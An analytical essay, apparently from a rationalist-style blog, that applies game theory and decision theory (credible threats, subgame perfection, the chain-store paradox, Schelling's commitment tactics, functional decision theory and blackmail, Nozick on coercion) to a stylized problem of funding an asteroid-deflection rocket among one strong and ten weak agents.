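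### Would anyone trust an asteroid to a contract?

*The Economics of the Asteroid Deflection Problem (Dominant Assurance Contracts)* (2023), a forum post that recommends these contracts for public goods in general, mentions executing everyone who doesn't pay for the deflection programme as one way to exclude them from its benefits. It rejects this as inefficient because protecting them costs nothing extra. Although that is a good reason not to kill free-riders, it is a weaker reason not to threaten them, because nobody is killed if the threat works.

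A commenter objected that a contract needing everyone's signature would be a terrible way to stop an asteroid. Somebody would refuse for an obscure reason, such as worshipping the asteroid as a god, and everyone would die because of a rule meant to prevent free-riding. The author replied that the contract should include only those willing to pay, but admitted that nobody knows exactly who they are. The organisers might therefore ask for too much, in which case "we all die from an asteroid", or too little, in which case some people free-ride. The author still thought this better than other mechanisms. The commenter wasn't persuaded, and added that free-riding doesn't matter if someone can pay for the whole mission alone.

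Such contracts can fall just short of their target. The post lists four earlier attempts to use them, and only one clearly succeeded. One of the failures, an offer to write a book review, attracted nine of the ten pledges it needed. In Tabarrok's calculations, the chance of success depends heavily on what the organiser knows about people's valuations. The most profitable contract for a large group succeeds only half the time if valuations are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, but it can succeed more than 99% of the time if they cluster closely around the average. An asteroid threat is probably closer to the second case, because nearly everyone values survival highly. An organiser who wanted to live would also care more about success than about profit.

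The organisers could also leave a margin for refusals. When the strong agent has 60 units, the contract could require eight signatures at 5 units each instead of ten at 4, so that two asteroid-worshippers could refuse without killing anyone. But two ordinary free-riders could also refuse, and they would end up with 65 units while the signers got 60.

Another commenter raised a more serious difficulty by asking whether the organisers would really give up if they ended up one person short. If they would, a single refusal lets the asteroid destroy the world, and the refund is worthless. If they would go ahead anyway, every state has a reason to refuse. Suppose all ten must sign for 4 units each and one holds out. The other nine can easily find the missing 4 units, so the holdout ends up with 65 units instead of 61. The contract is even weaker when the strong agent has 150 units, because the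 weak agents know that it will buy the rocket itself if they don't sign.

The strong agent may prefer coercion even to a contract that the weak agents would sign. With 60 units, it ends up with 1,000 under the contract and 1,060 if it successfully threatens the others into paying for everything. If a failed threat meant a failed mission, it would do better to offer a reliable contract unless its threat had at least a 94% chance of working.

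## Whether a threat to kill a needed helper can be believed

On the third view, the weak agents can safely refuse, because the strong agent would hurt itself by killing one of them. Suppose one weak state employs the engineers who are building the rocket's guidance system, and it refuses to pay its 10 units. Destroying the state won't bring in the money, and the attack would use up resources and make the rocket less likely to work. So a strong agent that wants to survive should complain and then leave the state alone.

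Schelling described the problem in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). Some threats are only statements of what the speaker would want to do anyway, such as fight back if attacked. But someone who threatens an act that would hurt both sides "has no incentive to carry it out either before the event or after." Once the target has refused, both sides would like to forget the threat.

### Subgame perfection

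Game theorists rule out empty threats with a stricter version of the Nash equilibrium. Suppose a game has one strong agent and one weak agent, and the weak agent chooses whether to contribute. If it refuses, the strong agent chooses whether to kill it, but would only lose by doing so.

This game has two Nash equilibria. In one, the weak agent refuses to contribute and the strong agent spares it. In the other, the weak agent contributes because the strong agent plans to kill it if it refuses. This is an equilibrium because the plan doesn't make the strong agent worse off as long as the weak agent contributes. But the strong agent would not carry out the plan if the weak agent did refuse.

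An equilibrium is subgame perfect if each agent's plan is its best choice at every point in the game, including points the game never reaches. We can find one by working backwards from the last decision. The strong agent would spare a weak agent that refused, so the weak agent refuses, and only the first equilibrium is subgame perfect. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, make the same point about a monopolist that threatens a price war against any firm that enters its market. Kamiński (2017) credits the economist Reinhard Selten with defining subgame perfection in 1965, after Schelling's intuitive idea of an incredible threat had proved hard to formalise.

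### When killing a helper pays

The two-agent game leaves out the other weak agents. If killing one of them keeps the rest contributing, the strong agent may gain from it after all.

Let *W* be the value of the strong agent's survival and *s* its chance of surviving if it spares the target. Killing the target lowers that chance by *d* and has a direct cost *k*, but it also brings a gain *G* from keeping the others paying. Sparing the target is worth *sW*, and killing it is worth (*s* − *d*)*W* + *G* − *k*. Killing is at least as good when

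*G* ≥ *k* + *dW*.

In the running example, the strong agent has 150 units, values its survival at 1,000 and demands 10 units from each of the ten weak agents. One refuses. Suppose that if the strong agent does not punish the refusal, the other nine also stop contributing and it has to cover their 90 units itself, so *G* is 90. Let the direct loss from a killing be 5.

| Fall in the chance of survival (*d*) | Cost of killing the target | How many of the other nine it must keep paying |
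|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 15 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 55 | 6 |
| 0.085 | 90 | 9 |
| 0.2 | 205 | More than there are |

A state that could offer only money is easy to replace, so its *d* might be 0.01. Killing it costs 15 and protects 90, and the threat holds. For the state with the guidance engineers, *d* might be 0.2. Killing it would cost 205, so the threat is empty. The break-even point is 0.085. (It falls to about 0.075 if the strong agent's savings are worth something only when it survives.)

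In the compliance condition, *q* is the chance that the strong agent carries out its threat. Weak agents that know all these numbers can work out *q*. It is close to 1 for the state that has only money and close to 0 for the engineers' state, so the engineers' state can refuse.

The sceptic's case gets stronger as the strong agent values its life more. If survival is worth 10,000 to it, the break-even point drops to 0.0085, and the weak agents can ignore its threats against anyone who matters even slightly to the mission. The case gets weaker if the strong agent has only 60 units and expects the other nine to stop contributing unless it punishes the refusal, because sparing the target would then make the mission fail. *G* is then roughly the value of the strong agent's own life, and even the engineers' state is in danger.

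If the strong agent killed the engineers' state at *d* = 0.2, the state would lose a life worth 50, and the strong agent would lose slightly more than four times as much. Schelling argued that a threat can work despite the harm to the threatener if the target believes it. In *An Essay on Bargaining* he gives the example of a driver who threatens to smash his new car into an old one. The owner of the old car may well give way, but only if he thinks the other driver would really do it.

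### Threats in front of an audience

The gain *G* comes entirely from the audience, meaning the other agents who see how the strong agent responds to a refusal and adjust their own behaviour. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong bases his argument on this audience in *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*. He imagines an extortionist with twenty targets. If one resists, the extortionist carries out the threat, and the other nineteen learn that it is serious. The extortionist may even hope that someone resists, because punishing one target then gets it full compliance from the other nineteen instead of grudging, partial compliance from all twenty.

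Armstrong's test for extortion is whether it would make sense to threaten a target that is certain to refuse. The strong agent's threat to a state that has only money passes, because killing that state costs 15 and keeps 90 coming in. With no audience, *G* is zero and the threat fails.

He contrasts this with brinkmanship, which is threatening to wreck a deal unless the other side offers better terms. Suppose a firm is negotiating with twenty possible partners and wrecks one of the deals to show that it is serious. The other nineteen will then offer it fewer and worse deals, because nobody has to do business with it. An earlier post, *Extortion and trade negotiations*, separates the two by what happens to someone who resists. When trade talks fail, both sides go without a deal, but a victim who resists an extortionist ends up worse off than if the extortionist had never made a threat.

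One commenter asked about Walmart, which can refuse to buy from any supplier that won't cut its prices. That looks like brinkmanship, yet it seems to have worked. Armstrong replied that it was closer to extortion, because a small supplier with no other possible buyer has to sell to Walmart. In his example, Walmart turns down an offer of $10.50, even though finding another supplier will raise its cost to at least $11, and then publicises the refusal. On his account, the difference between brinkmanship and extortion depends less on the kind of threat than on whether those who hear it can leave.

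The weak agents can't leave. They share a planet with the strong agent and are within reach of its weapons, so on Armstrong's account a threat to kill them should work better than a threat to walk out of talks about the rocket. But they can still withhold things such as trade, information or their engineers' best work. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that carrying out a threat shows a willingness to be highly uncooperative, which may make others less cooperative too. It acknowledges that gangsters and school bullies can gain respect this way, but tentatively concludes that carrying out a threat usually harms the threatener's reputation. If killing one weak agent leads three others to hide their money, *G* is 60 instead of 90. If it leads someone to sabotage the launch, *G* could be negative.

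### The last target has no audience

The figure of 90 also assumes that none of the nine others has contributed yet. If the strong agent collects from the weak agents one at a time, and each sees what happened to those before it, the gain from punishing a refusal shrinks as the collection goes on.

| Target that refuses | Payments still to come | Largest *d* at which killing it pays |
|---|---|---|
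| First | 90 | 0.085 |
| Fifth | 50 | 0.045 |
| Ninth | 10 | 0.005 |
| Tenth | 0 | None |

The strong agent would lose at least 5 by killing the tenth weak agent, and nobody would be left to persuade. The tenth can see this, so it refuses. The ninth knows that the tenth will refuse whatever happens, so killing the ninth would protect no payment, rather than the 10 in the table. The ninth therefore refuses too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier agent, back to the first, so the strong agent collects nothing.

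This is Selten's chain-store paradox. A chain store faces one possible competitor in each of several towns, and the competitors decide in turn whether to open a shop. Fighting a newcomer with a price war costs the store more than sharing the town with it. The backward reasoning implies that the store will never fight and that every competitor will enter. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, add that even if the store had fought every earlier competitor, the next one would still expect it to share the market peacefully. Yet it seems natural for the store to fight the first few newcomers to frighten off the rest, and Selten found this strategy appealing too. Kamiński writes that experiments have greatly reduced the appeal of backward reasoning in some games.

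The paradox matters for how the strong agent collects the money. A public demand to all ten weak agents at once helps each of them trust that the others will pay. But if they all have to pay on the same day, a killing after that day has no audience left to influence, because everyone has already paid or refused. Yearly instalments would keep the audience in place for longer, but everyone knows the launch date and therefore which instalment is the last.

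The unravelling cannot start without a known last target. Milgrom and Roberts show that if a firm faces an endless series of challengers, a believable threat to fight them all is one possible equilibrium among many. A strong agent is in a similar position if it expects to need help against further asteroids, with no known last one.

### A small doubt about the strong agent

The backward reasoning also depends on everyone being certain what the strong agent wants. Kreps and Wilson, and separately Milgrom and Roberts, showed that a very small doubt about this can be enough to make the reasoning fail.

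In Kreps and Wilson's model, the competitors think there is a slight chance that the monopolist enjoys fighting. This gives even a monopolist that doesn't enjoy it a reason to fight, because fighting keeps the competitors unsure, while giving in once would reveal the truth and lead every later competitor to enter. The early competitors can work this out, so they stay away and the monopolist rarely has to fight.

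Even a tiny doubt can be enough to deter competitors if many targets are left. In one example, the last competitor stays out only if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that the monopolist enjoys fighting. For the one before it, 25% is enough, and the threshold halves with each extra competitor still to come. When more than ten are left, a chance of one in a thousand is enough.

With the numbers of the running example, the threat becomes believable even faster. A weak agent that is sure the mission will succeed pays 10 if it sees at least a 20% chance of being killed for refusing. In the model, the last target therefore pays if it thinks there is at least a 20% chance that the strong agent likes killing. This threshold falls by a factor of five for each earlier target, to 4%, 0.8%, 0.16% and 0.032%. Suppose the weak agents put that chance at one in a thousand and think that losing one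 of them would not affect the mission. The first six pay. The seventh refuses because its chance of being killed is only about 12.5%. If the strong agent spares it, the last three refuse too. The strong agent then pays the remaining 40 units itself and ends up with 1,110, compared with 1,150 if every weak agent had paid and 1,050 if none had.

Kreps and Wilson find that even when the strong agent loses more from a killing than it gains from one payment, early targets still give in if the series is long enough. Ten targets are too few to make the threat against the guidance engineers' state credible, because the strong agent would lose 205 by killing that state and gain at most 90 from even a perfect reputation. Only a strong agent that enjoyed killing or cared little about dying would carry out the threat. The engineers' state can refuse unless it thinks there is at least a 20% chance that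 it faces such an agent.

Milgrom and Roberts use a different kind of doubt, in which competitors suspect that the firm may be following a simple rule, such as always fighting or always sharing. Even as these suspicions shrink towards zero, the threat can still deter people, and the chance of an actual fight also falls towards zero. Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with observing that a threat can work even if every weak agent knows that the strong agent dislikes killing. If the weak agents are not sure that the others know this too, each still has to fear being made an example of.

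Real cases are harder to interpret. Milgrom and Roberts mention shipping companies that used "fighting ships" to undercut new rivals, but say it is hard to tell whether the companies meant to deter later rivals. Dal Bó applied Kreps and Wilson's reasoning to a corrupt judge, who has an incentive to build a reputation for giving defendants who don't pay bribes harsher sentences than they deserve. The judge has an advantage over the strong agent, because giving one defendant a long sentence doesn't endanger the judge.

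*Credible threats in extortion* (Konrad and Skaperdas, 1997) explains how a gang's threats can be credible without relying on reputation. In the model, the gang invests in its capacity for violence in advance, and its victims are unsure how much it has invested. Extortion occurs only when there are many potential victims, and it then involves some actual violence.

### Binding itself in advance

A strong agent with a bad reputation, or none, can try a commitment, a step that binds it in advance to an action it might later prefer not to take. Schelling uses a legal phrase to describe the aim, which is to leave the other side with the "last clear chance" to avoid disaster. For example, a driver who sees that another car is going too fast to stop has to give way.

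Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, says that such a step must be observable and irreversible. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a device that will automatically poison the atmosphere after a nuclear attack, but the device isn't observable because the Americans haven't been told about it. The strong agent would have to show the weak states a missile system that fires at any of them that hasn't paid by a deadline, and prove that nobody can switch it off.

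It would also have to trust the system completely. Slantchev warns that even a tiny chance of a false alarm makes full automation extremely dangerous. Here, a delayed bank transfer could trigger the threat and destroy the team building the guidance system. A binding threat to that state gains 10 units if it works and loses 205 if it fails, so it is worth making only if the chance of failure is below about 5%.

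The strong agent could instead hand the decision to someone with less reason to back down, such as a general who doesn't believe in the asteroid. Schelling suggests someone whose pay or reputation depends on carrying out the threat and who suffers none of the further harm. This works only if the weak agents believe that the strong agent has given up control. Slantchev points out that a ruler used to unlimited power may refuse to believe that a president has to listen to Congress. The weak agents could doubt a dictator's promise to obey a general for the same reason.

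Vague terms also undo a commitment. If the strong agent threatens to punish any state that fails to do its fair share, both sides will want to agree after a disappointing contribution that the share was fair. Schelling therefore recommends tying the threat to visible acts and leaving as little room as possible for judgment. A demand for ten units by 1 March, for example, is hard to reinterpret.

### Leaving something to chance

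Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, suggests threatening a risk of disaster when nobody would believe a threat of certain disaster. Since a 20% chance of death is enough to make a weak agent contribute, the strong agent need not threaten more than, say, 25%. Exposing the engineers' state to that risk carries an expected loss of about 51 (a quarter of 205), which is less than 90. The threat therefore passes the test that a threat of certain death failed, provided that the other nine see a 25% risk as a real punishment.

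The strong agent might roll the dice and then ignore the result. If the result was to kill, the agent would again compare 205 with 90 and spare the state. Schelling's answer is that the final decision must lie partly outside the threatener's control. During the Cold War, an American president might never have chosen to start a nuclear war over a small Soviet advance. But a crisis put forces on alert, and a false alarm or a panicking officer could then have started a war that neither side wanted. The strong agent could create a similar risk by surrounding the engineers' state with warships whose crews are nervous.

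Schelling also imagined two climbers roped together at the edge of a crevasse, as History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* recounts. They are arguing, and each wants the other to give in. Neither would believe a threat to jump, since both would die, but either could move a little closer to the slippery edge. The strong agent and the engineers depend on each other to survive in much the same way.

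These threats need a danger that comes in degrees. In another of Schelling's examples, a hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver, who speeds up and refuses to slow down until the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. If the car were perfectly safe below sixty miles an hour and certain to crash at sixty, the driver could not make a useful threat by speeding up. The driver is also in danger while the hitchhiker decides. If the warships have a 5% chance of starting a war before the engineers' state can pay, the strong agent's expected loss is about 10 units, as much as it is demanding.

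A threat of this kind can remain credible even after a state ignores it. If the state holds out for a month and no war starts, it has learned little about the risk, just as someone who survives a round of Russian roulette has no reason to think the game is safe.

### Smaller harms and outright seizure

The strong agent can avoid much of this trouble by threatening something less than death. Suppose it threatens a trade embargo that would make the engineers' state lose 12 units but let the guidance team carry on working. If *d* falls to 0.01, the strong agent would lose 15 by imposing the embargo, and the threat is credible again. But the target must now be much surer of the punishment before it complies. It would give up 10 to avoid a 20% chance of death, but would give up the same amount to avoid the embargo only if it thought the embargo was at least 83% likely.

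Schelling noted that people who would not believe a threat of violent death might still give in when someone cuts off their food, and that landlords remove tenants more easily by shutting off the utilities than by threatening to evict them. He also recommended breaking a large threat into small ones. Recipients of foreign aid may not believe a donor that threatens to end all of it, but the donor can cut a little each time they misuse funds, and the first few cuts make the later ones believable. *Factors of extortion scenarios* likewise lists partly carrying out a threat as a way to show commitment.

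A strong agent whose only punishment is killing is vulnerable to what Slantchev calls salami tactics, in which the other side takes steps too small to trigger the threat. A weak state might send 9 units instead of 10, then 8 next time. Nobody would expect the strong agent to destroy a state over one missing unit, but the threat of a small fine would be believable.

Smaller harms do give the target a chance to build a reputation of its own. Kreps and Wilson also studied a monopolist that meets the same rival repeatedly, when each suspects that the other may be the kind that never gives in. The result is a game of chicken in which both keep taking losses, hoping the other will stop first. A state under an embargo can hold out like this for years while the asteroid approaches.

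Finally, the strong agent may not need a threat. Schelling's *The Diplomacy of Violence* distinguishes taking what you want from making someone give it to you.

Hurting a victim gains the strong agent nothing unless the victim changes its behaviour, whereas force can take things from a victim who never gives in. If seizing 10 units from a weak agent costs the strong agent 5, the strong agent profits from every seizure, whether or not others are watching. This also stops the unravelling, because the strong agent would gain by taking the tenth weak agent's money even with no one left to intimidate, so the tenth agent can no longer refuse safely.

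The strong agent can seize only what it can carry off, such as money, metal or a finished rocket. The option of seizure also weakens its promise to leave a state alone if it complies, since a state that has paid 10 still has 5 left to take. Skilled work is much harder to seize. The strong agent could occupy the engineers' offices, but it would still need the engineers to design the guidance system properly, and it might not discover a deliberate mistake until the rocket missed.

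## Whether the weak should refuse to pay

On the fourth view, a weak agent should refuse to contribute even when it fully believes the threat. Contributing might save its life today, but the strong agent made the threat only because it expected the weak agent to give in.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagined a world where people cannot hide their dispositions from each other. Some become "threat-fulfillers", who always carry out their threats even when this hurts them too. They could enslave everyone else by threatening mutual destruction. Others could defend themselves by becoming "threat-ignorers", who never give in. A threat-fulfiller would not threaten a threat-ignorer, because the threat would fail and carrying it out would harm them both.

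Parfit uses "threat" only for harm that would be worse for both sides. If the harm would be worse only for the target, he calls it a warning. Killing the guidance engineers' state is a threat in this sense, because the strong agent would lose 205 units by doing it. "Hand over 10 units or we will take them" is a warning if seizing them would use up only 5. Refusing does not discourage a warning, so the argument for refusal covers only harm that the threatener would rather not inflict.

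### Choosing an act or choosing a policy

Under causal decision theory, an agent picks the act that will have the best consequences in its current situation. A weak agent that is certain to die if it refuses will therefore pay, because losing 10 units is better than losing a life worth 50.

*Functional Decision Theory* (2017), a paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, uses a blackmail case to show what is wrong with paying. A blackmailer has information that would do $1 million of damage to both herself and her victim if published. She writes a program that will publish it unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She predicts people perfectly and runs the program only if she expects payment. A victim who follows causal decision theory pays, since $1,000 is much less than $1 million. The blackmailer knows this, so she runs the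 program.

An agent that follows functional decision theory instead asks what would happen if its way of deciding led to a different answer. The blackmailer's prediction also depends on that way of deciding. If the agent's way of deciding led to refusal, she would have foreseen this and never run the program. The agent therefore refuses, even after receiving the blackmail letter, and blackmailers who can predict this don't blackmail it.

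Updateless decision theory is closely related. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) defines a policy as a map from everything an agent might observe to what it would do. An updateless agent chooses the best policy before it takes account of its observations. The paper points out that a causal decision theorist would pay a blackmailer, but would build a robot that refused. According to *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), an agent that follows functional decision theory gets the benefits of commitment without having to find a way to bind itself, as long as the other side can predict it well.

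Refusing is the better policy only if the threatener predicts refusals accurately enough. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of those who would refuse, a refuser loses $900 on average, which is still better than paying $1,000. If she is wrong more than 0.1% of the time, paying is the better policy. A weak agent can tolerate a higher error rate because its life is worth only five times the demand, so it should refuse if the strong agent would mistakenly threaten and kill it less than 20% of the time.

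That calculation assumes the strong agent will buy the rocket if it makes no threats, as it does when it has 150 units. With only 60 units, it can't buy the rocket. If it foresees that the weak agents will refuse and so makes no threat, they may fail to organise themselves, and then everyone dies. A weak agent that expects this would rather have a policy of paying, because it then ends up with 55 instead of 0. An agent that chooses a policy therefore refuses only the threats it would prefer never to have received.

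### When the threat arrives anyway

Parfit agreed that it can be rational to become a threat-ignorer, someone disposed to ignore threats, but he denied that this makes it rational to ignore a threat once it has been made. In his example, two people share a desert island, and one enslaves the other by threatening to destroy the island with a bomb. The other escapes slavery by becoming a threat-ignorer. The bomber later forgets this and demands a coconut. The threat-ignorer refuses, knowing that the bomber always carries out threats, and both die. Parfit thought this refusal was irrational, even though it came from a disposition that had been worth acquiring.

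The philosopher David Gauthier disagreed, arguing that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that is good for the agent to have. He later allowed people to drop a disposition that had made their lives worse. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, replied that the disposition might have saved the islander's life years earlier and so have been worth having overall. Gauthier's revised view would then still imply that the islander should refuse to hand over the coconut, even if a rescue party has just landed on the beach.

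The philosopher Schwarz makes a similar objection in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Suppose a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer would save you from ruin. Schwarz considers it irrelevant that people who refuse are rarely blackmailed, because "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He admits that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises. He also points out that functional decision theory requires an agent to imagine that a mathematical function gives an answer it does not give. Nobody has a good account of how to reason from such an impossibility, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this is an open problem. A weak state would therefore find it hard to work out how closely its decision is tied to the strong agent's forecast.

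*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests a way around the dispute. Everyone agrees that if you can bind yourself in advance to refuse blackmail, you should. The essay treats the refusal as loyalty to a commitment your past self would have wanted to make, and leaves open whether it is rational at the time. It accepts that this can have terrible results. In one example, a nearly perfect predictor puts a bomb in a box only if it expects you to avoid that box. You can see the bomb, and your only other choice is a box that will cover your living room in glitter. Someone who kept the commitment would take the bomb and burn to death, because taking that box was the better plan before the predictor made its one-in-a-trillion-trillion mistake.

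Schwarz prefers to change what the agent cares about. A proud person who would rather ruin a blackmailer than pay will refuse even under causal decision theory, and is therefore a bad target. A weak state could get the same protection from voters who would throw out any government that paid.

A public promise not to pay may not be convincing on its own. *Factors of extortion scenarios* reports that all the major Western powers signed a G8 commitment not to pay ransoms to terrorists, but only the United States and the United Kingdom kept it. The essay suggests that the others may care less about their international prestige. A strong agent would look at a weak state's past behavior before believing such a promise.

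### Giving in some of the time

A weak agent doesn't have to refuse every time. It can comply with a probability just low enough that threatening it doesn't pay. Suppose that the strong agent gains *g* if the target complies and loses *l* if it has to carry out the threat. If the target complies with probability *c*, the threat is worth *cg* − (1 − *c*)*l* to the strong agent. This is positive only if

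*c* > *l* / (*g* + *l*).

A state that has only money can pay 10 units, and killing it costs the strong agent 15. The strong agent therefore gains on average from threatening it only if the state complies more than 60% of the time (15 divided by 25). At 59%, the strong agent loses an average of 0.25 units per threat.

| Threat | Gain if the target complies | Loss if carried out | Highest safe chance of complying |
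|---|---|---|---|
| Kill a state that has only money, demand 10 | 10 | 15 | Just under 60% |
| Kill the same state, demand 15 | 15 | 15 | Just under 50% |
| Kill the engineers' state, demand 10 | 10 | 205 | Just over 95% |
| Seize 10 units at a cost of 5 | 10 | None (a gain of 5) | No chance is low enough |

Complying some of the time is better than always refusing when a threat is made by mistake. A state that always refuses loses its life, worth 50. One that complies 59% of the time loses 26.4 on average and is still not worth threatening. The engineers' state can comply almost every time, because the strong agent would lose so much from even one refusal in twenty.

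The idea comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and both get nothing if the other rejects the split. A player who thinks $5 is fair can accept an offer of $4 slightly less than five times in six. The proposer keeps $6 when the offer is accepted, so they expect just under $5 on average and would do better by offering an even split. Two players who disagree about what is fair can still reach a deal most of the time.

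A weak agent can use this method when it agrees that it owes something. Suppose the strong agent has 60 units and demands 10 from a weak agent that would pay 4 without a threat. The demand now has to bring in less than 4 on average, so the weak agent can comply just under 76% of the time.

The method has practical weaknesses. The target has to know roughly what the strong agent stands to gain and lose, and the strong agent has to believe that the target will let chance decide whether its people live. The strong agent might also repeat its demand after a refusal, so a single draw has to settle the whole dispute. If the target drew again for a second demand, with the same 59% chance of giving in, the chance that it gave in to one of the two demands would be 83%, well above the safe limit.

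Some researchers try to make the threat harmless instead. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) describes giving an AI agent a second goal that its owner doesn't care about, and having it respond to threats against that goal as it would to threats against the real one. A threatener can then target the second goal, and if the agent refuses, carrying out the threat harms nothing the owner cares about. A weak state might similarly treat the loss of an empty island as seriously as the loss of its capital. Unlike a policy of never giving in, this doesn't make the threatener worse off. But it works only if the threatener believes the state would give in to save the island, and chooses the island as its target.

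### Stones and first movers

A refusal policy prevents threats only if the threatener takes it into account. A driver should swerve to avoid a rolling boulder, because a policy of not swerving has no effect on where boulders roll. Some strong agents may likewise make threats without predicting whether the weak agents will refuse, either because they can't or because they don't care to, and then kill anyone who does.

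Suppose a weak agent might meet either a stone or a strong agent that predicts it accurately. If it always pays, it loses 10 in either case. If it always refuses, it loses nothing when it meets the predictor but dies when it meets the stone. Refusing is therefore better only if the chance of meeting a stone is below 20%.

One reply is that a ruler might hand missiles over to an automatic system because weak states give in to automatic threats. If those states were known to refuse automatic threats too, the ruler would have no reason to build the system. Weak agents should therefore contribute when the threat would have come whatever their policy was, and refuse when someone designed it to make them contribute. But a strong agent that designed its threat for this purpose would try to hide that, and the weak agents might not be able to tell.

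The strong agent could also commit first, by announcing that it will punish every refusal regardless of what the weak agents have decided. The weak agents could ignore this and keep refusing, but the strong agent could ignore their refusal policy for the same reason and carry out the threat. *Factors of extortion scenarios* finds no obvious solution even when each side can read the other's source code. The target might refuse and the threatener give up, or the threatener might commit and the target give in.

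In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases but does not find the usual arguments for this compelling. A policy of refusing to pay clearly helps against an opponent that adapts to it, but this doesn't show why the strong agent should be the one that adapts.

Being good at prediction may even be a disadvantage. *Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions an argument that the worse predictor gains, because the better predictor can see the worse one's commitments and has to respond to them. Suppose the strong agent's spies can confirm that a weak state's constitution forbids payment, while the weak state doesn't know what the strong agent has promised its generals. Only the weak state's commitment can then influence the other side.

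A strong agent can also gain by threatening a weak agent that is certain to refuse, if others are watching and killing one refuser keeps the other nine contributing. The refuser then dies even though the strong agent correctly predicted its refusal, and a random policy doesn't help either. If the other nine will refuse whatever happens to the first, the strong agent no longer has this reason to threaten it, so a refusal policy protects a weak agent much better when the others share it.

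### Refusing without dooming everyone

Refusal is also more dangerous when the strong agent has only 60 units. If all ten weak agents keep their money, the rocket doesn't fly. But they could refuse the demand and still help, by each paying 4 units early and announcing that no threat will make them pay more. The strong agent would then have to choose between adding its 60 and dying. It ends up with 1,000 if it pays, so it should pay. The danger is that it waits until it is too late to launch, hoping that the weak agents will give in first.

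The weak agents can go further and threaten that if the strong agent kills any of them, the survivors will contribute nothing. This would do little when the strong agent has 150 units, because it could still buy the rocket itself. With only 60 units it couldn't, and it would die. Carrying out the counter-threat would also kill the survivors, so the strong agent has good reason to doubt it. But coercion would save it only 60 units, so if it thinks there is more than about a 6% chance that killing someone will stop the mission, it does better to contribute those units.

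The engineers' state has a more believable counter-threat. If it stops work, the mission's chance of success falls by 20 percentage points. The strong agent then loses 200 and the engineers' state loses 10, a fifth of the value of its life. The state could use this counter-threat to protect itself, or promise to stop work if the strong agent killed anyone else.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that people find it easier to commit to counter-threats than to threats, because a counter-threat is retaliation. Potential targets can pledge to defend each other or to punish anyone who makes a threat, even if the threat is never carried out. They can also invest in things that are useless to a threatener, such as knowledge. But other states may not be able to tell these preparations from plans to attack, and a conflict can get much worse if both sides retaliate.

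### Extortion or enforcement

Refusing every demand backed by punishment would mean refusing to pay taxes. A weak agent therefore needs to know whether it faces extortion or enforcement. An extortionist threatens harm that would be pointless if threats couldn't change behaviour, while an enforcer punishes people for breaking a rule that leaves them better off than they would be without it. The same demand can fit both descriptions, since a government may have no reason to jail a tax evader except to make people pay.

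Whether a rule leaves people better off depends on what it is compared with. One baseline is what would happen without threats. By this test, the demand for 10 is extortion when the strong agent has 150 units, because it would have bought the rocket anyway. When the strong agent has 60 and nobody would have paid without the threat, the same demand saves the weak agents' lives and counts as enforcement. If the weak agents would have managed to pay 4 each without the threat, the demand is extortion again, because it leaves each of them 6 units worse off.

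This baseline favours successful free-riders. With 150 units, the weak agents end up with 65 only because the strong agent pays for everything, and even a demand for 1 unit would count as extortion. A second baseline asks what each agent owes. The answer depends on how they should share the 100 units:

| Sharing rule | Each weak agent's share (strong agent has 150) | Each weak agent's share (strong agent has 60) |
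|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the value of survival | 3.3 | 4, because the strong agent runs out of money |
| In proportion to wealth | 5 | 7.1 |
| Equal shares | 9.1 | 9.1 |

All of these shares are below 10. Under any of these rules, part of the strong agent's demand is what the weak agents owe, and the rest is the strong agent's own share.

The philosopher Robert Nozick used both of these baselines in his 1969 essay *Coercion*. He held that a proposal is a threat if it makes things worse for the recipient than the normal and expected course of events, and an offer if it makes them better. "Expected" can mean what will probably happen or what morally should happen. Nozick imagined a slave whose owner beats him every day and proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what should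 happen. When the two baselines differ, Nozick used the one that the recipient would prefer. The slave would prefer what should happen, so the owner is making a threat.

"Pay or we will destroy you" is a threat on either reading of Nozick's test, because a weak state neither expects to be destroyed nor deserves it. "Pay or we won't launch the rocket" is a threat if the strong agent would otherwise launch it or has a duty to. If the agent would not launch it and owes the others nothing, the demand is an offer to sell them protection. The test doesn't settle whether a threat is justified, since most people think that some of the law's threats of prison are fair.

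The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave one reason why the weak might be obliged to pay. In *Are There Any Natural Rights?* (1955), he argued that when people restrict their own freedom under the rules of a joint enterprise, they have a right to similar restraint from those who benefit. Under this fair-play principle, as it is now called, nine weak agents who have paid for the rocket have a claim against a tenth who has not. If the strong agent has paid nothing, the nine also have a claim against it, and it has no such claim against the weak.

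Nozick rejected the principle in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Suppose your neighbours take turns entertaining the street over a loudspeaker, a day each. You have enjoyed listening, but you never agreed to take part. Nozick argued that you don't have to give up a day when your turn comes, because people can't create a debt by giving you something you didn't ask for. He added that the principle would at least have to require your benefits to exceed your costs. The rocket easily meets that condition, since even an equal share of 9.1 is far less than a life worth 50. The claim that you would rather have gone without it is also much less plausible for the rocket than for the loudspeaker. The objection still has some force against a demand for more than a fair share.

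A third baseline is the rule that all agents would accept before they knew whether they would be strong or weak. When the strong agent has 150 units, the payoffs total 1,700 whoever contributes. Coercion would only use up resources on threats and add a risk of failure, so agents who didn't know their position would have no reason to allow it. When the strong agent has 60 units, they would accept some enforcement to avoid a total of 0. They would probably also prefer a demand for 4 units to a demand for 10, since a unit matters more to an agent with 15 than to one with 60.

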